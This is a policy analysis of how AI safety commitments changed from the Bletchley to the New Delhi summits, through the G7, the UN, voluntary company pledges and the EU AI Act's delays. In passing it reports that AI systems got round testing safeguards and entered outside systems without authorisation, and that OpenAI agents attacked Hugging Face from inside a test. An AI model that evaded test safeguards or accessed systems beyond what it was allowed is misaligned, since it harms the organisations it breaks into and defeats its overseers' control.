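Washington's reasons for not signing the summit statement have to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech there, which did not discuss the statement's wording. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off, and complained that European digital rules burdened American firms. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether those rules would serve the public or the incumbent. He also warned other countries against partnering with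 authoritarian governments on AI, an awkward message at a summit whose statement China was signing. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, and called for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. Britain publicly wanted more on governance and security, while Vance wanted less governance. Britain's refusal is hard to count as a rejection of safety, because the government complained that the text was too thin on a subject close to the Bletchley agenda.

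### New Delhi

Britain's position looked less principled a year later, when it signed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which contains even less on governance (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The United States, China and Russia also signed. The official list of signatories now includes 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, so a few probably signed late. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

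The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories called for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures. The sentence on security goes further than the Paris declaration did and might have helped Britain to sign, but it would hardly have met its objection about practical clarity on governance. Britain had either lowered its standard or never applied it as strictly as its spokesperson implied.

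The American signature is easier to explain. The United States could return to the series because the New Delhi declaration required nothing of it. The Paris statement's title promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to ThePrint, and its signatories endorsed the UN process. The New Delhi text uses neither adjective, does not mention the UN process, and stresses national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

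Governments settled most of the declaration's wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft dated 10 February that is nearly identical to the final text, so the omission of risk did not result from last-minute negotiations. Fortune reported that the declaration came out a day later than expected. Since the wording had barely changed, the delay may have concerned who would sign.

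There is a serious case for India's choice of subject. Most countries do not build frontier models and want affordable computing power, trained workers and systems that work in their own languages. Bletchley's signatories had also promised to help developing countries gain AI capacity. New Delhi produced a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for others to copy, and a "Trusted AI Commons" of shared tools, benchmarks and best practices. Of these, the Commons comes closest to Bletchley's interest in testing. Companies made separate voluntary pledges, as they had at Seoul. New Delhi built on the earlier summits' work on access but dropped everything they had agreed on catastrophic risk.

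| Summit | Stated purpose | Signatories | Notable absences | On catastrophic risk | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Next steps for the safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None among the countries listed as taking part | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A scientific report, further summits, a statement on government testing |
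| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | China | "Severe risks" from chemical and biological weapons and from loss of human oversight | Risk thresholds to propose before Paris; a network of institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest; narrower digital divides | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK | None; the only risk named is to information integrity | A public interest AI platform; observatories on work and energy |
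| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits and resources | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Nigeria and Türkiye, of the Bletchley group | None | Voluntary charter, shared tools and guiding principles |

The summit texts gained signatures as they lost substance. Seoul's ministerial statement, the most precise text on danger, has fewer than a third as many national signatures as New Delhi's. Part of the increase reflects longer guest lists, so the numbers cannot show that strong wording drove countries away. China's record suggests that wording may have mattered, though. China signed the general warning at Bletchley, did not sign the specific one at Seoul, and signed both later texts, which contained no such warning.

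### What became of Bletchley's projects

The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report. After the summit, the British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers asked for the final version before the French summit. Bengio's team delivered it on 29 January 2025.

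About a hundred experts contributed to that edition. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD backed it by nominating members to its advisory panel. The United States was one of the thirty, but it had taken part under President Biden, who left office nine days before the report came out. About thirty countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU, supported the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. The United States declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed to TIME.

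The report summarizes evidence and recommends no policies, so backing it does not commit a government to any. The American withdrawal is therefore easier to explain as distaste for the whole international effort than as resistance to regulation. The work continued, and researchers at American universities still contributed, but the report now lacks the formal support of the country where most frontier developers are based.

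The summits have made little use of the International AI Safety Report, which gave governments the shared scientific basis for policy they had wanted at Bletchley. The first full edition came out twelve days before the Paris summit opened, and the second came out sixteen days before the official date of the New Delhi declaration. Neither summit's declaration mentions the report.

Government testing also survived in the national institutes and the network that links them, though with changes of name and membership. The annual meeting continues, with hosts chosen up to 2028. The Seoul thresholds lapsed, as no later summit text returned to them and the countries that had promised joint proposals never presented any at Paris. The promise was only an ambition, so its loss is a mild reversal, but it was the one task in the series that might have established when governments should act together.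 Individual companies later set their own thresholds, but these do not give governments an agreed point at which to step in.

### The G7's three texts

The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, changed its focus even faster than the summits did. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, its leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. They asked developers to find and reduce risks throughout a model's life, test it before and after release, and publicly report its capabilities and limits. Their examples of risks included help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves.

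The theme of the June 2025 G7 summit in Canada was prosperity. In their text, the leaders promised to drive the adoption of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", to make better use of it in their public sectors, and to "power AI now and into the future" (G7, 2025). The word "safety" is missing, as Kraus noted, but the leaders did not withdraw the 2023 code. The opening of the text also refers to reducing "negative externalities", a term economists use for harm to other people, which is vague enough to cover almost anything.

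The G7 leaders returned to frontier models at their June 2026 summit in Evian, France, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), an economic communiqué, gave the subject one paragraph. It asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and potential risks of AI with regulators and technology companies, and asked the group's cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph does not use the word "safety" either, but unlike the opening of the 2025 statement, it responds to a specific development in frontier models and assigns work to particular officials.

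Days after the order against Anthropic, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. President Macron of France, whose own summit had named no risk beyond information integrity, now called regulation imperative. He accepted that the models could be dangerous but criticised the American restrictions as too nationalist. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

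Over three years the G7's focus moved from how developers should behave, to how countries could profit, to how officials should protect banks and who should get access. The 2026 tasks are narrower than the 2023 code, covering finance and hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. But central banks and cyber agencies already have staff and legal powers in those fields, so instructing them may change more than another voluntary principle for companies would.

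### The UN, Washington and Beijing, and Canada's board

The UN has the widest membership of any forum and is probably the least likely to agree on anything precise. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about forty countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked for AI governance to centre on human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as the threats. These priorities are much closer to the Paris summit's agenda than to Seoul's.

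The UN's new scientific panel partly overlaps with Bengio's report, so a government that wanted to ignore one could now cite the other. The General Assembly approved the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has more states behind it, while the report concentrates on general-purpose models and has already had two full editions.

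The incidents of summer 2026 led some countries to go further. On 22 September, during the General Assembly, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Türkiye, issued a joint statement that AI systems had got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation. They proposed exploring an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds ..." (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The proposal revives part of the work ministers had set themselves at Seoul 28 months earlier, but with a much smaller group of countries. The same day, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

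Canada has the most developed proposal for such a body, a Technology Stability Board modeled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to watch the global financial system and recommend rules, and Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired it for seven years. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the new board would check before release that models behave as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

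The comparison with finance is useful only up to a point. The Financial Stability Board cannot compel anyone, and its recommendations take effect because national supervisors, who already had the power to inspect banks, apply them. Few countries have an official with a comparable right to inspect an AI laboratory, so a board that copied the financial model would have few national authorities able to apply its recommendations. Solomon's version goes further by testing models itself, but it would need companies to provide them, and the leading companies are in the United States and China. Without American support, the board could still examine openly released models, pool incident reports, and test whatever models companies chose to submit.

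The proposal for a global safety board has gained support, but the board has not yet been set up. Uuk notes that the open letter to EU leaders in November asked them to back it. On 3 December, after an apparent AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the board was more urgent than before, but he did not answer directly when reporters asked whether it would definitely be set up (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

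The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, also deal with each other directly. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called it simply the China–US AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those talks did not lead to a lasting process, which is a reason to judge the new dialogue by whether either government uses the incident channel to send a real warning.

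An incident channel between Washington and Beijing is the closest thing so far to the narrow security talks that Ó hÉigeartaigh expected Washington to accept. But it leaves out all other countries, including Kenya and Chile, which signed the same warning as the United States and China at Bletchley. The channel does not alert them if a model escapes its test environment.

The European Union still wants a global pact. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push after the American midterms, hoping that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a deal easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress was an opening but would take time. She is right that it will take time, because the president negotiates international agreements and Trump will be in office until January 2029. Congress can hold hearings,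 pass domestic rules and put pressure on the White House, so the midterms improved the prospects for American law more than for a treaty. Burnham's hope for a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency, faces the same obstacle.

### Whether the risk work moved

The summit texts support the claim that the series drifted from risk to opportunity about as well as texts can. The dangers they named changed from catastrophic harm to specific weapons and loss of control, then to information integrity, and the last text named none. Changing hosts explain some of this, since each country chose its own theme. They do not explain why France, India and other governments that had signed detailed warnings in 2024 were willing to omit them later.

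Defenders of the process reply that the summits only launched the risk work and that other bodies now do it better. This is largely true of science and testing, since a meeting of ministers is poorly suited to examining models. Bengio's report and the institutes were separate from the declarations almost from the beginning, and both could continue without a communiqué.

The reply is weaker on political commitments. The Paris summit dropped the thresholds in February 2025, and for more than a year no comparable group of governments took them up. The G7 returned to frontier models only after Mythos, and the twenty-country statement, the Canadian board and the US–China channel all came after the attack on Hugging Face. This is hard to describe as a transfer, because governments dropped the subject and returned to it when something went wrong. That pattern fits the view that policy swings with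 events better than the view that it matures steadily. The new efforts are also divided in a way the old agenda was not, because the twenty countries want an institution but the United States and China have most of the models.

No summit in the series has been held since the incidents. The next is in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, followed by one in the United Arab Emirates in 2028. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the Geneva meeting on a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027* (2026) reports that Switzerland has set two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It also reports that Switzerland says it will carry forward discussions from all four earlier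 summits.

The programme uses the word "safe" again, but applies it to the use of AI. An agenda limited to use would not cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. The Swiss government set its priorities before it knew about that attack, and it has until June to widen them.

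## Whether companies' voluntary commitments held

Governments dropped catastrophic risk from their summit texts after Seoul, but companies' own promises about it stayed in place. For a few months in 2025, after the US duty to report large training runs ended and before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, those promises were nearly the only constraints on companies in this area.

Companies made these promises to the White House in July 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three times, so their promises can be compared over three years in which their models became much more capable.

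### What the companies promised

Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft were the other signatories in July 2023, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to red-team every major public release, meaning that insiders and outside experts would attack the model to find out what harm it could do. The testers would look at biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, reward outsiders who found flaws, make AI-generated images and sound identifiable, and guard their unreleased model weights, the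 learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief run it.

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains the full text of the companies' voluntary commitments. Its introduction describes a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments specifies when a company would withhold a model. A company could find a dangerous ability, report it and release the model anyway without breaking any of them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations.

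At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies reaffirmed most of the 2023 list and added a commitment it lacked, to set risk thresholds. Each would define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how it had chosen that point. If no safeguard could keep the risks below a threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

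This is a much stronger promise than the one made in 2023, but each company chooses its own thresholds and may define them by capability, estimated risk or "other relevant risk factors". The companies also expected to change their approaches, and promised to publish their reasons whenever they did.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four layers of oversight in the one-page 2026 accord. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and is meant to stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. The 2023 red-teaming pledge was tied to public releases,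 so it would have done little about the agents that broke into outside organisations during companies' own tests.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, then 8 more | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Testing | Red-teaming for major public releases | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Internal monitoring during training and deployment |
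| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Promise to hold back a model | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the threshold | None |
| Outside check | External red-teamers; rewards for finding flaws | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model | A safety framework, and reasons for later changes | None in the four layers |
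| Relation to law | Lasts until similar regulation takes effect | Not mentioned | Codifying it "may make sense" over time |

The 2026 accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments on outside auditing, but it sets no thresholds and includes no promise to hold back a model or publish anything. Its signatories did not withdraw from the Seoul commitments, so those still formally apply to them. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and at Seoul but not in 2026.

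### Who kept the promise to publish

Four leading developers agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. Almost six months later, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is easier to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) listed four companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up. Three of the four had published theirs by the month of the Seoul summit. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from about then, shows frameworks from eleven of them, including a draft from xAI.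 Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signatories.

Mistral, the most prominent AI company in the summit's host country, was among the companies that had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a document about AI on its own devices, but METR counted neither as a frontier safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that Nvidia had become the twelfth company with a published policy by March 2025.

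Eight of the twenty signatories had not complied by November 2025, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in China in 2024, so the three signatories' noncompliance does not show that Chinese companies reject such commitments. Any count made after California's law took effect would reflect legal as well as voluntary compliance.

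The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that cared about it to publish. Seven did so between September 2024 and the Paris summit, and only one more did in the following nine months. Nobody punished the companies that didn't publish. Some of them could argue that the promise never applied to them, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but they knew when they signed what kind of models they built.

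Outsiders have found it harder to check the 2023 pledges. The November 2025 update to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept them inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Some of the difference may be due to what outsiders can see, since anyone can see marked content but companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights.

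### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

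Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores against the standard of nuclear power are not surprising, because that industry has had decades to develop its practices. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which requires no new science.

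The companies' risk thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments, were also weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic had not published how it defined its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said it was uncertain how to choose one, and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. This may comply with the Seoul text, which lets companies withhold sensitive details from the public if they share them with trusted bodies, but the public cannot tell when a threshold has been crossed.

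METR's comparison showed that the same twelve policies all set conditions for halting development or deployment. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and did not make clear who would decide. The findings are compatible because a company can set conditions for stopping without committing to stop when they are met.

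Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments between versions without clear justification. This is probably the most obvious departure from the Seoul text, which asks companies to publish their reasons for changes.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. Another organisation might have weighted the criteria differently, but that would be unlikely to turn a median of 18% into a good mark.

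The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers safety practice more widely, including research and governance. Anthropic again got the highest overall grade, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran more tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral and xAI, which had both signed at Seoul, received failing grades, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek. Severe grades are unsurprising from a campaigning group, but the changes in ranking suggest that companies that made the same promise in 2024 have since gone in different directions.

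### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly. Version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on what the company calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

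According to Semafor, the purpose was to avoid slowing development. The exception for a close race makes sense if one careful company's pause would leave a less careful rival to build the dangerous model at about the same time. On this view, a company with a long lead can use some of it for safety work, while one without a lead would lose influence over the technology by pausing and gain little safety in return.

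Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. An obvious objection to Anthropic's reasoning is that a pledge to pause matters most in a race, because a company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing and hardly needs a promise to do so. If every company makes its caution depend on the others', none of them has to stop first. Stelling and colleagues warned of this danger in 2025, when they found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could lead them to weaken their standards together.

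The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold, which has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds and expected their approaches to evolve. It could also define a threshold by how much its model adds to the danger from models already on the market, but that threshold would give the public very little protection because it would rise whenever a competitor released something dangerous.

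Anthropic's amendment of its halting pledge seriously weakens the case that pledges last, because the company had the best-scored framework and the strongest reputation for caution. It is less clear how much protection was lost. The pledge had to hold when it became hard to keep, and no outsider could have enforced it then. Most other companies had left their halting promises too vague to need such an amendment. Anthropic also still ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index five months later, so either the graders gave the pledge little weight or its competitors' policies were worse in other ways.

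Company leaders have moved some way towards a joint pause, which would answer the argument that a company may lose ground to rivals if it stops alone. In September 2026 Sam Altman endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of frontier models, according to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. But competition law is an obstacle. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, and that the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise the same concern. Companies that agree to stop together may end up in court, and only a government can remove that risk.

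### From a pledge to a statute

Some argue that voluntary pledges do not need to last if they are a first step toward a law. The best example of such a pledge is the promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

Twenty companies had voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and eight had not done so. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compared that promise with a draft of the EU's code of practice, under which developers would adopt a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, and found that the core elements were the same. California's SB 53 went further by requiring every developer above a certain size to publish its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the frameworks must also cover models that a company uses only internally, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

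California's law may resemble the Seoul text because legislators copied it, or because they and the governments that wrote the Seoul text both worked from the frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023. Either way, the law followed what leading companies were already doing. That made the duty easy for them to accept, and it may explain why this promise became law when others did not.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model above a threshold did not become a legal requirement in the same way. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's fines attach to a developer's own framework, so a promise to pause is enforceable only if the developer has written one into it. A company that removes such a promise leaves the state with less to enforce. Anthropic made its change less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is not evidence of motive, and the reported reason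 was competition, but the law gives every developer some incentive to write a less demanding framework. What counts as a violation is also still legally unclear.

Later laws took on the vagueness of the Seoul commitments along with their wording. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the EU AI Act all expect developers to assess severe risks but largely leave the method undefined. A court or regulator judging whether a company's assessment was good enough would find no agreed standard in any of them.

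A pledge can acquire some legal force without a new statute. A company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deceptive practices, or an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it has misled investors, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026). Customers can write the promised controls into their contracts, and courts may come to treat those controls as reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers this an advantage of the 2026 accord, since the Federal Trade Commission could punish a broken promise without the government licensing anyone. But someone has to show that the promise was broken, and the accord neither names a supervising agency nor specifies what an auditor must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

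The accord may not become law as the Seoul promise did. In 2023 the companies made promises on matters Congress had not yet regulated, and the White House said it would seek legislation. By September 2026 the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, and Crowell & Moring notes that the bill contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation. A voluntary version of a pending bill can show legislators that the bill's requirements are practical, but it can also give them a reason not to pass it.

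The accord's first deadlines are close. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting with officials to form their internal teams by the end of the year, which is also the deadline for hiring auditors. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim" to meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, much as they could see whether it had published a framework before Paris. But they may not learn what the auditor finds, because the accord sends the reports to the company's own board.

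## Whether the EU AI Act survived its delays

In the EU, frontier developers are accountable to the European Commission as well as to their own boards. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission can demand documents, test a model, fine its developer and take the model off the market. It gained these powers on schedule on 2 August 2026, the date set in the AI Act two years earlier. Six days before that, the EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to sixteen months.

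### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems for jobs like hiring, lending and policing, and left most other software alone. A model that could do all of these jobs did not fit the scheme. In the first half of 2022, France held the presidency of the Council, where member governments negotiate EU law, and proposed extending the Act to such models. That December the governments adopted a joint position that did so in outline. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament went further, voting in June 2023 for specific duties on the developers of foundation models.

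France changed its mind in November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations. In a joint paper with Germany and Italy, it argued for self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". Mistral had raised 105 million euros that June, and Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral", according to Kraus.

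The objection had some merit. The cost of complying with duties on model developers is largely fixed, so OpenAI could pay it far more easily than a start-up a few months old. But without such duties, the European firms that built products on these models would have been legally responsible for flaws they could not see or fix.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model took on modest duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, and only systemic-risk models carried heavier ones. Outsiders estimated at the time that GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had passed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, and that Mistral's models had not. The negotiators left the details to a code of practice that developers would help shape. The three governments therefore failed to prevent binding rules but won substantial concessions on who would bear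 them. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 was still stricter on frontier developers than the 2021 proposal, which had contained no duties for them.

### What the provider of a systemic-risk model must do

A developer that offers a model in the EU, which the Act calls a "provider", first estimates the computation used to train it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption at that point. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities.

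Some duties apply to all general-purpose models. The provider writes technical documentation, tells companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training content. For a systemic-risk model, Article 55 of the Act adds four more:

- test the model, including by organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
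- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattack.

A provider that releases a model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

The Article 55 duties are very general. For example, they require companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying which risks to look for or how low they must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in that detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, civil society and governments. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models.

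A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it examines at least four dangers: loss of human control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It defines tiers of risk in advance and states which it will not accept. It then tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and proceeds only if the results leave the risk in an acceptable tier with some margin for error. It reports its evidence and reasoning to the AI Office.

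After release, the company keeps monitoring the model. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen days for other kinds of harm. Signatories have also promised to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if those risks are no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

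As under the Seoul commitments, a company chooses its own tiers. But a regulator now receives the framework and the test results, and can ask why the company set the tiers where it did.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but it appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, as did Mistral, whose prospects had worried France in 2023. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Code is only one way to demonstrate compliance, so a company that does not sign must still persuade the AI Office that its own method meets the same duties.

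### What the Omnibus postponed

Legislators planned from the start for the Act to take effect in stages, with the high-risk rules among the last. To prepare for those rules, European standards bodies had to write harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant, and each member state had to appoint authorities to check compliance. The standards and the appointments both ran late.

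In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have started the high-risk duties only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with final dates in case that never happened. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and kept the final dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies against planning for a further extension. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponing the first high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August.

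| Duty or power | Date as enacted in 2024 | Date after the Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties and fine providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
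| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

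The delays changed nothing in the rows on frontier models. The Act already gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. A regulator investigating an incident therefore has to check when the company released the model involved, as well as who built it.

The delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules exempts some systems permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its maker later changes the design significantly. If a company starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, the tool can stay exempt for as long as its design stays much the same, while a rival's tool that goes on sale two months later must comply from the first day. The Omnibus moved the cut-off for such tools from August 2026 to December 2027, which exempts another sixteen months' worth of new systems. Frequent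 updates may bring many of them under the rules, though companies and regulators will probably argue over which changes count as significant.

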